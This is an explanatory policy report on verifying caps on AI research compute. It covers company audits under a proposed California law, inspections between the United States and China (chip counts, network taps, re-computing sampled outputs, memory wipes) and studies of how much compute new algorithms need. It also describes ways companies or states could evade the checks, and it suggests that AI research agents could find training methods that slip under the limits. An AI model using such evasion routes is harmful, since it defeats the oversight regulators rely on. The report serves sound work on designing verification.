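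They also suggest a compromise in which a regulator could drop the exception for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both, if their definition proves too hard to apply. Without either exception, a company's internal work would count towards the cap whatever its purpose. The auditor would mainly need to know whether the computing served an outside customer, which contracts and payments could usually show. Research that a friendly startup does for the developer would remain a problem.

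### The November example

Once the company has sorted its jobs, it estimates how much capacity stood idle, including spare chips, chips down for repairs and new equipment not yet in use. It can then calculate the shares. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company without a cap and one for the same company after it moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | After the shift | Counts as capability research |
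|---|---:|---:|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | Yes |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% | Yes |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% | No |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | No |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% | No |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | No |

Without a cap, capability research takes 66% of the company's compute, counting the 2% of customer use that feeds into training. For example, a company might save its model's best answers to customers' programming questions and train the next model on them. The AI Futures Project's August proposal ruled this out, while the November proposal allows it but counts the compute.

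A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 33.6 million chip-hours available over two weeks. The 64% used for capability research is about 21.5 million chip-hours, and the 7% of idle capacity is equivalent to leaving 7,000 chips unused for the whole period.

In the first example, research of both kinds takes 68% of the company's compute, or 73% if idle chips are left out. That share is realistic, since Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 imply nearly the same proportion.

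A cap needs a clear rule on whether idle chips count towards the total. If they do, a company with 7% of its capacity idle can use about 16% of its working chips for research under a 15% cap, and a company with half its capacity idle could use 30%. A regulator could prevent this by calculating the share only from chips in use. Either way, auditors would want to confirm that idle chips were idle, perhaps from electricity records, since a busy chip draws much more power.

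Sorting matters more once a cap applies, as the second example shows. Without a cap, the company has 27% of its compute in the three working categories that don't count as capability research. If a tenth of that work were really capability research, the true total for capability research would be 4% higher than reported. After the shift, those categories contain 73% of the compute, and the same rate of mislabelling would make the true total more than a third higher than reported. The cap would also give the company a reason to mislabel work.

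### Publishing the report

Along with the shares, Dean and Larsen would have the company publish its method, its chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as something other than capability research. Larger projects would be more likely to be selected.

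If a tenth of the compute in the sampled group really went to capability research, and each draw is independent, the chance that a sample of 30 includes none of the mislabelled work is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If only a twentieth was mislabelled, the chance rises to 21%, but a company that kept doing it would face a new sample every two weeks. In the second example, a tenth of the "other research" category is only about 1% of the company's total compute, so the sample could limit this kind of error fairly well. However, it depends on honest descriptions and can't include projects that never appeared in the log.

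SB 27's monthly reports would show how much compute goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal. A regulator would still need to define risk reduction, since the same project can fit two of these categories.

Dean and Larsen want the reports to appear where false statements can be penalized. They would start with the safety frameworks that developers already have to publish under SB 53, another California law. Later, the figures could move into financial reports or a new regulatory filing with stronger penalties. They expect companies to check their own reports more carefully as a result, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure the reports were true.

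### What the auditor has to check

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. One is to check that the computing the auditor can see matches the reported shares. The other is to make sure there isn't more computing somewhere else.

For the first task, an auditor could pick jobs from the log, read the code and talk to the people who ran them. This requires a lot of access. The AI Futures Project imagines auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. It adds that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating.

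The search for missing compute relies more on physical and financial records, such as chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills. Outside estimates can also help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. If a company reported far less than its estimate, an auditor could ask why. But these totals don't show how much of the compute went to research.

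The main kinds of misreporting are hiding compute, labeling research as something else, and having research done on computers outside the company. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could do the last two without lying outright, by interpreting the rules in their own favor. They would therefore require each company to state explicitly that it isn't doing either. Executives could still lie, and employees could mislead the executives.

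Some of the arrangements needed for auditing may be in place before any cap. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures such as compute allocation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Safety auditors may not be the right people to check a company's chip records, but both jobs require access to confidential systems. SB 27 would not require independent checks until 18 months after its cap began.

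### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. This is a forecast by supporters of the policy about a system they designed, so it deserves less weight than results from an actual audit.

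The summary of the estimate omits what the 6% error is a percentage of, and the two obvious interpretations have very different consequences. Suppose a company reports exactly 15% under a 15% cap. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, its true share could be as high as 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the law allows. If the error is 6% of the reported research figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%.

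| | Error of 6 percentage points | Error of 6% of the research figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest true share if the company reports 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Highest true share if the company reports 5% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Highest reported share that keeps the true share within 15% | 9% | about 14% |

It is safer to assume the larger error, because a company that wanted to exceed its limit would hide research among its other work, which makes up most of its compute under a cap. The amount it could hide therefore depends more on how much compute that other work uses than on how much research it declares.

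A six-point error would also matter more as the cap tightened. It would hardly matter under a 60% cap, but under a 5% cap a company could be doing more than twice as much research as it reported. If the cap were 15%, a regulator could allow for the error by requiring companies to report no more than 9%, but an honest company would then lose two-fifths of the research that the law meant to permit. Better auditing would let the regulator use a smaller margin, which would benefit honest companies too.

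Even a perfect audit would check only that a company had applied the definition of research compute correctly. If the definition left out work that turned out to be very useful for advancing AI capabilities, the cap would restrict less than intended even if the company made no errors in applying it. Over-counting has the opposite effect, since some of the reported research would contribute nothing to capabilities. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

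### Counting compute and judging safety

A count that could be wrong by 40% is still easier to check than a direct judgment of safety. In August, the AI Futures Project also described a system in which outside experts would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe, with an illustrative limit of roughly 1% a month. The assessors would have to make these estimates before anything went wrong. If one said 0.3% and another 3%, they could argue about their reasons, but no record would show who was right. The group also worried that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use such a subjective system against a company it disliked.

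*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable metric for deciding which general-purpose models needed closer scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early in a model's life. It also warned against relying on training compute alone. Anthropic has called compute in general "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

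These advantages are greatest for simple quantities, such as the number of chips or the share of work done for customers. Separating capability research from safety research requires expert judgement, and two competent auditors could reach different answers from the same log. But they would be disagreeing about a particular job of a known size. If that job used 0.5% of the company's compute, the dispute could change the reported share of capability research by at most half a percentage point.

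A regulator could avoid most of this sorting by limiting only large training runs. Lifland thinks that would be a mistake, because researchers would keep developing better methods while the runs were paused. Progress could then jump when the runs resumed, and competitors might steal the unused methods in the meantime. If Lifland is right, a cap based on a rough count of all research compute may slow AI more usefully than one based on a precise count of training runs.

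IFP wants government and industry to build a data centre where they can develop and test ways of verifying AI work. The classification rules need testing too, and that would be much cheaper. A regulator could give the same few hundred log entries to several experts and see how often they agreed on which were capability research.

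## Checking a cap between rival states

A company that files a false compute report in California risks a fine, and an employee who knows the report is false can tell the attorney general. The United States and China would have neither safeguard when checking each other. A government that wants its companies to exceed a cap can help them hide the work, and no foreign court can make it open their records. Inspections are also risky for the host, because an inspector who reads a company's research logs can pass its best ideas to the rival state.

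Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system designed for the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies, the inspected side wants to break the rules secretly, and the inspecting side wants to steal models, code and data. Cankaya works at MIRI and published the design as a working draft so that specialists could find its mistakes.

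Inspectors have an advantage because a cheating state must hide every illegal job. If random checks have a 20% chance of catching each one, a state that needs 20 such jobs has about a 1% chance of hiding them all. The checks therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as the risk and consequences of getting caught outweigh the gain from cheating.

But a suspicious result is rarely clear proof of cheating, because a mismatch in the records may also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the two governments excuse every mismatch, a cheater can pass off violations as faults. If they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that they measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate anything unusual.

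### Finding and registering the chips

Monitoring declared data centres achieves little if a state has enough undeclared ones. A state can show visitors a data centre, but it can't easily show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims.

The search would start with chip sales records. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so the records of a few suppliers cover most of the stock. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary, suggests comparing those records with the chips that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*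 adds intelligence reports, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where inspectors suspect a violation.

The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the power demand of a leading system to that of 250,000 households. If growth continues, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. But a shortage of power may push companies towards smaller, scattered sites.

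Chips are hard to count from outside, as revisions to one public estimate show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* combines chip sales, company accounts and studies of data centres to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Two weeks later it added an estimate of the chips smuggled into mainland China. A million H100s can perform about 6e26 FLOP in a week, enough for some 600 training runs at MIRI's proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP.

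Governments with access to suppliers' confidential records should do better. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the group's proposal for an international agreement. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's correction implies, the untraced 1.5% would equal about 300,000 H100s. The estimate looks optimistic given that intelligence agencies' counts of hidden tanks, warheads and similar assets have had a median error of about 15%. Chips may be easier to count than missiles, though, because so few factories make them.

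The untraced share would shrink as states registered new chips. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that only about 0.1% of the world's compute might escape monitoring. MIRI's draft agreement warns against relying on the percentage, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A secret project with 300,000 chips is just as capable if the rest of the world buys more.

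### Inspecting the sites

Once the states have located the chips, they have to get inspectors to them. According to the MIRI draft, remote checks aren't enough at first, partly because a chip's owner could refuse to install the software the checks need. Inspectors would therefore have continuing physical access to the chips.

Under Cankaya's proposal, inspectors would watch the perimeter of each data centre, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. They would also guard the cables of their own monitoring devices and use sensors to detect unusual radio or sound signals. The host could make spying harder by insisting on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

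These inspectors could count the chips and see how they connect, but couldn't see what the chips were computing. The simplest remedy, proposed in AI Frontiers, is to let them into the AI companies as well. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have read-only access to each other's company messages, code, work logs and computing records, and could question the staff. The commentary argues that the companies already collect most of this information, so a slowdown needs political will but no new technology.

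The objection to whole-lab inspection is that rivals would learn each other's secrets. AI Frontiers replies that governments can already steal them by hacking the companies or bribing employees. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases. That comparison is limited because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, while a research log may contain the whole method. Governments would also have to open any military AI projects that the cap covered. Still, whole-lab inspection is the only proposal here that could start without further engineering.

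### Checking what declared chips are doing

Governments that reject such open access need a way to check the computing without seeing the secrets. Some recent chips could help because they can confirm what code they ran while keeping the data private, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack by a state. Cankaya thinks rivals should give up on finding a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the circuit layout, a change that would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

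Most current proposals therefore monitor the chips from outside and rely on racks of chips exchanging far more data in training than in inference. During training, racks constantly exchange updates to the model over connections that can carry around 400 gigabytes a second. When the same racks answer customers, they mostly exchange text, which might need only about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes 2.5 seconds over the fast connection but would take almost four months at 100 kilobytes a second.

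Inspectors could remove the fast cables or install devices that limit the traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. These limits would also hinder some legitimate services, such as video generation. Some newer training methods need far less communication, so a limit that stops ordinary training may only slow them down.

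#### Re-computing a sample of outputs

Inspectors can learn more by checking the content of the traffic. In Cankaya's design, a device called a network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. It turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the other country, while the owner keeps the data.

Later, the other country picks some hashes at random. The owner has to produce the matching data in an isolated computer system inside the data centre, where each side's own machines run the declared model on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the other country learns that this part of the record was true but doesn't see the customer's question or the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar way of collecting evidence but leaves open which kinds of work should be lawful and how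 to find undeclared chips.

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every output. If one output in 1,000 is false, checking 5,000 random outputs will find at least one false one more than 99% of the time. Deciding what counts as false is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, as chips don't always round numbers in the same order. In current prototypes, about 1% of the output can differ even when no one is cheating, so a state could hide cheating among those differences. Software can remove this randomness, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that doing so reduces performance by about 5%.

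#### Wiping the memory

A model in training exists as numbers in the chips' memory, so wiping the memory erases the training progress. After each wipe, the operator would reload an approved model and resume serving customers.

The inspectors need proof that the wipe was complete. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, a report from a hardware firm that builds verification tools, describes one method. The inspectors send a short starting code, which the machine must use to calculate enough random-looking numbers to fill its whole memory. They then ask for the numbers at a few random locations and allow too little time to calculate them again. A machine that returns the right numbers in time must have stored them, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

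Amodo tested wiping on a small Raspberry Pi computer and then on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From the results, it estimated that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Doing this hourly would take up more than two-thirds of the machine's time, while doing it daily would take only 3%. Including the disks would raise the time per wipe to around 24 hours, because they are slow to fill. Data centres could avoid this delay by keeping disks out of the racks, but that would require redesigning the racks.

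#### Proof of work or memory

The third method is to show that the declared work leaves little capacity for anything else. Inspectors re-run a sample of customers' requests, measure the computing or memory they need, and estimate the total for all requests. They then compare this total with the capacity of the data centre's chips. If 10,000 chips are running and the declared requests need 9,600 of them, at most 400 chips' worth of computing is left for undeclared work.

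This is harder in real data centres because demand falls at night, and in the records idle chips look the same as chips doing secret work. The operator would have to switch off the idle chips or give them harmless calculations that the inspectors could check.

### Whether the checks would slow training

In 2026 a researcher spent about a week studying whether governments could use such methods to slow training quickly and cheaply, and concluded that the existing prototypes would hardly slow it. One reason is that reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference and needs relatively little communication. The researcher also assumed that a state might keep about 5% of its compute in secret data centres.

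The researcher thought that any one of three stronger measures would make training with current algorithms impractical.

| Measure | What it would have to achieve | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Account for more than 95% of the computing or memory | No robust demonstration |
| Memory wipes | A full wipe every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes without disks, about 24 hours with them |
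| Re-computing outputs | Leave less than 0.01% of output open to tampering | About 1% in prototypes |

The 95% target follows from the assumption about secret data centres. If a state already has 5% of its compute hidden elsewhere, reducing the unexplained share at declared sites to far below 5% would gain little.

Preparing these measures might take about a year. They could then delay training by at least another year while developers looked for algorithms that worked around them. That would give governments two years in total to build more robust measures, such as better security features in chips. The researcher was at first unsure whether any of the three could be ready at short notice, but later became more optimistic, especially about proof of memory and re-computation.

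These estimates assume that people invent the new algorithms. All three measures depend on training needing much more communication than inference, and the researcher saw no fundamental reason why it always should. AI systems that do research quickly might find training methods that fit within the limits in much less than a year. They could also run many experiments on small models, each within a single rack, and share only the results. The limits might still slow AI down a great deal, since nobody knows how little communication training can require.

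This makes it important to start early. Lifland and colleagues' December 2026 analysis of SB 27 gives median forecasts, all in 2027, for when an AI will outperform human AI researchers. If these forecasts are right, a year of preparation begun in December 2026 would end at about the time the measures became least reliable.

### What each kind of cap demands

A cluster limit is the easiest cap to check, because inspectors only need to count the chips at each site and see how they are connected.

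A run limit also requires evidence of what the chips computed. For small sites a chip count may be enough, since 1,600 H100s would need a week to reach 1e24 FLOP even if they did nothing else. Larger sites could run for months, so inspectors would need records of the work. The states could simplify this by allowing only inference with approved models at those sites. Inspectors would then not have to measure individual training runs there. If the agreement allowed some medium-sized training, inspectors would have to check that too.

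A research-share cap is the hardest to check because someone has to classify the work. Re-computation can confirm that an approved model wrote a piece of code, but not whether the request came from a paying customer or one of the company's own researchers. Cankaya considers the secret use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, and expects that a system able to catch it could also catch secret training. The design uses AI "inspector agents" to read the sampled records inside the isolated system. These agents would face the same disputed cases as a company's auditor, and two rival governments would first have to agree on what counts as research. Whole-lab inspection has an advantage because a human inspector can ask what a job was for.

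Hidden chips matter less under a share cap than under a run limit. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its compute, uses all of that for research, and keeps to a 15% cap on the rest. Its true research share is about 16.3%, which is modestly over the cap. The same hidden chips could break a run limit, because a single secret run is enough to violate it. A treaty with a run limit therefore depends mostly on finding every large cluster, while one with a share cap depends mostly on separating research from other work at known sites.

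### What is ready

Governments could begin with sales records, satellite images, electricity data and site visits, none of which requires new technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of computing, where it is located and how it is divided between training and inference. Between rival states, the equipment would also have to resist tampering.

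Bandwidth limits, network taps, re-computation and memory wipes exist as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines taps and re-computation on a rack of H200 chips. A rack holds a tiny part of a modern data centre's chips, so the pilot can show that the two methods work together but not that they work at scale. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data, are further from practical use. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the calculation.

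Few of these tools have been tested against a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds the monitoring system and another tries to break it. The system should estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, and detect if someone moves the chips or exceeds the approved network traffic. A government-funded team controls the test plan and will publish both failures and successes.

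Forecasts of when the monitoring technology could be ready vary widely. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants for the work, predicts that the technology for the AI Futures Project's plan will take one or two years. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The UN board found no consensus on monitoring built into the hardware. The most optimistic experts thought tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough for production at scale, while the most pessimistic expected "total impossibility".

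## What past research shows about the compute that new ideas need

Even a perfectly verified cap would do little if researchers can find better algorithms with very little computing. Past research papers offer some evidence, because they often report which models the researchers trained and on what chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) used these details to estimate how much computing went into 36 past innovations, then counted how many would have fitted under a cap. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

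The paper's conclusion supports the case for a research ban. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft treaty includes such a ban alongside a limit on training runs. Barnett presented the paper as "initial work" at a 2025 workshop, and it lists many limitations.

### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett began with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the most capable open models when Meta and DeepSeek released them in 2024. Both companies had described in detail how they trained these models. From these descriptions, and those of three earlier models in the same families, Barnett listed 36 methods that the developers used in pretraining. The methods range from the transformer to techniques for splitting a large model across hundreds of chips.

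For each method, Barnett estimated the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and added them up. The total for the transformer paper was 4e19 FLOP, run on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The total for a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once was 3.9e23 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the researchers didn't have to train a whole model to show that the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The research on one technique for splitting up models used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

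Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

Barnett then applied two hypothetical caps, one equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other a limit of eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, though both are far stricter than anything in SB 27. The experiments in all 36 papers total about 1.5e24 FLOP, which a company with 100,000 H100s could perform in four hours.

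Barnett expects higher limits to matter in future. If the growth continues, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that need negligible operations, will take about 1e24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. Caps at these levels might slow algorithmic progress, even though they are only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The first figure happens to match MIRI's proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP, but MIRI's limit applies to a single training run, while Barnett's figure is the total for all the experiments behind one innovation. Barnett's argument therefore applies more to a research budget than to a limit on single runs.

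### How far the count supports the conclusion

Under a limit of 1e21 FLOP, 18 of the 36 innovations would have fitted, but this result depends heavily on the older ones. The 18 include the nine that used negligible operations and none of the eight from 2024. One of those eight used almost three times the limit, and the other seven used at least 66 times the limit.

This could mean that the easy ideas are running out, or that researchers in 2024 had more chips and used them. The papers don't show which, because they report how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett points out that with less compute, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

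The result for eight H100s is weaker still, because Barnett found no hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations, including all eight from 2024. The two caps would also stop different work. Six of the 18 innovations that fit under 1e21 FLOP needed more than eight H100s, so a law with both limits would have allowed at most 12 of the 36.

Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, which can use a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, including experiments and failed runs, took 82% of the 8.3 million chip-hours, and the final models took 18%. Development's share was about 50% in the team's earlier work, and it rose because each new stage of training needs its own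 experiments.

Companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used new financial disclosures from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and estimated that final runs took 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending across three companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on final runs, although one might expect smaller companies to avoid most experiments by copying the leaders.

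These shares don't show how far to correct Barnett's figures, because many of a company's experiments tune a particular model and aren't meant to produce a new method. A rough test is to assume that every innovation whose compute could be measured really took ten times the published amount. The number that fit under 1e21 FLOP would then fall from 18 to 14, so failed experiments alone don't overturn Barnett's count.

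**Proof at large scale.** Barnett mostly counted the compute used in the first paper on each idea. Before a company uses a new method in an expensive training run, it needs to know that the method still works at that size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

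"Fill in the middle" training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, appears in the catalogue twice. The experiments that introduced it in 2022 used 6.6e22 FLOP, and two years later DeepSeek used another 8.6e22 FLOP to check it. A cap could leave companies with many promising ideas but too little compute to find out which ones work in a large model.

### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

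Barnett's count also gives every innovation the same weight, although a few may be responsible for most of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues started from one well-known estimate, that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the innovations that produced this gain.

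The researchers first trained small transformers and swapped out one modern component at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, improved the efficiency of small models by less than a factor of ten.

When the researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, they found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extrapolating, they estimated that the advantage was 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. Developers could increase the advantage without inventing anything new, by training larger transformers.

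Improvements of this kind are called scale-dependent. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute of a run of 1e19 FLOP, and this multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase in run size. The method then multiplies effective compute by 8 at 1e21 FLOP and by 32 at 1e23 FLOP. If a law cuts the largest run from 1e23 to 1e21 FLOP, compute falls by a factor of 100, but effective compute falls by a factor of 400, from 3.2e24 to 8e21 FLOP. If the method doubled effective compute at every run size, both would fall by a factor of 100.

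The second scale-dependent improvement concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase both equally. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived shows how much compute this correction saves:

| Training compute under the old advice | Reduction in compute from the correction |
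|---:|---:|
| 1e20 FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 1e21 FLOP | 1.8-fold |
| 1e22 FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 1e23 FLOP | 7.3-fold |
| 1e24 FLOP | about 18-fold |

In all, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels. Two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, together contribute a factor of about 1,300, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, those two changes make up 88% of the gain from 2017 to 2023.

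These numbers are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Even under the more favourable of two ways of calculating the total gain, a 25% change in the measured difference in how the two designs scale would move it from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 36,000-fold. The two changes still account for most of the gain across that range. The study didn't include experiments on better training data, which may be just as important.

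### What scale dependence means for a cap

Barnett measured how much compute it took to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the idea helped afterwards. The transformer shows how different these two measures can be. Its inventors needed only 4e19 FLOP, and it already clearly outperformed the LSTM in small models. A strict cap would probably not have prevented its discovery, but would have made it much less useful.

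The study that found the Chinchilla correction used about 1e23 FLOP, by Barnett's estimate. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that the need for this much compute helps explain why nobody found the error sooner. Under a cap of 1e21 FLOP, developers might never have noticed the error, but they would have lost little, since the correction saves less than half of the compute at that size.

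If most improvements are like these two, a run limit would work better than Barnett's count implies. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, concluding that governments would have less need to ban research. Progress at a fixed run size may be much slower than MIRI assumed when it proposed its ban.

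Scale dependence is less encouraging for a research-share cap, because training runs can keep growing as the company buys chips. Forethought expects larger runs to make scale-dependent improvements more valuable and easier to notice, which would make it hard to hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how far the argument could go. Researchers often assume that a model's capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

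C = A × T

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, both formulas give a capability of 100. If AI agents then raise A to 1,000 while a cap keeps T at 10, the first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100. Under the second formula, a run limit would eventually stop progress however good the algorithms became.

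The real world is unlikely to be that extreme. Cunningham and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academics already do. The historical pattern would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap.

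Some evidence suggests that small runs leave plenty of room for improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven training methods and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 1e19 FLOP, the better text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the better methods only a 3.7-fold increase. A limit at GPT-2's level would have let developers use almost all of that 12-fold gain.

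Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which also have room to learn from mediocre text. If so, a run limit would remove some of the benefit of better network designs while preserving the benefit of better data. They also warn that selecting better text from the same internet can't continue indefinitely. They didn't test text written by AI.

### Reinforcement learning and research by AI agents

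Barnett's catalogue and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues both cover only pretraining. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning seems to have needed large models to get started, because a model has to succeed sometimes before the developer can reward it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn rewards. Epoch AI thinks that training a model like GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. A strict run limit in 2019 might therefore have delayed reasoning models by years. The same limit today would have less effect, because companies already have models good enough to train this way.

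Nobody has published a good measurement of whether later improvements in reinforcement learning also depend on scale. Forethought calls the question "deeply uncertain", though it thinks they likely depend strongly on scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have not published most of their scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

The Olmo 3 accounts show that research on reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute. Development took 91% to 93% of the chip-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 68.5% for pretraining. The model's practice attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and developers must generate new ones for every experiment. A cap on all research compute would therefore heavily restrict this work. But the accounts have the same weakness as Barnett's papers, because they record what one team used and can't establish how much less it could have managed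 with.

Past papers provide even less evidence about research by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Barnett's catalogue ends in 2024 and counts only the compute for experiments, so it leaves out the compute that such agents use.

Agents might be especially good at research that needs little compute. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automated researchers could find better training data by testing many options on small models. If that works, a run limit would do little to stop it, and a research budget would have to be tight enough to limit the number of tests.

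However, Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made quick progress at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further gains. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly, and each 1% of speedup cost an estimated $2,500 or so. METR published this result in July 2026, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

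## Forecasting how much delay a cap buys

Barnett's catalogue shows roughly how much compute past innovations took, but a legislator choosing a cap needs to estimate how much later AI will reach a dangerous level of capability if companies have less compute for research. That delay depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute, how much compute companies use for research before the cap, and how much progress separates current AI from the dangerous level. Forecasters mostly have to guess at all three.

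### A model with two inputs

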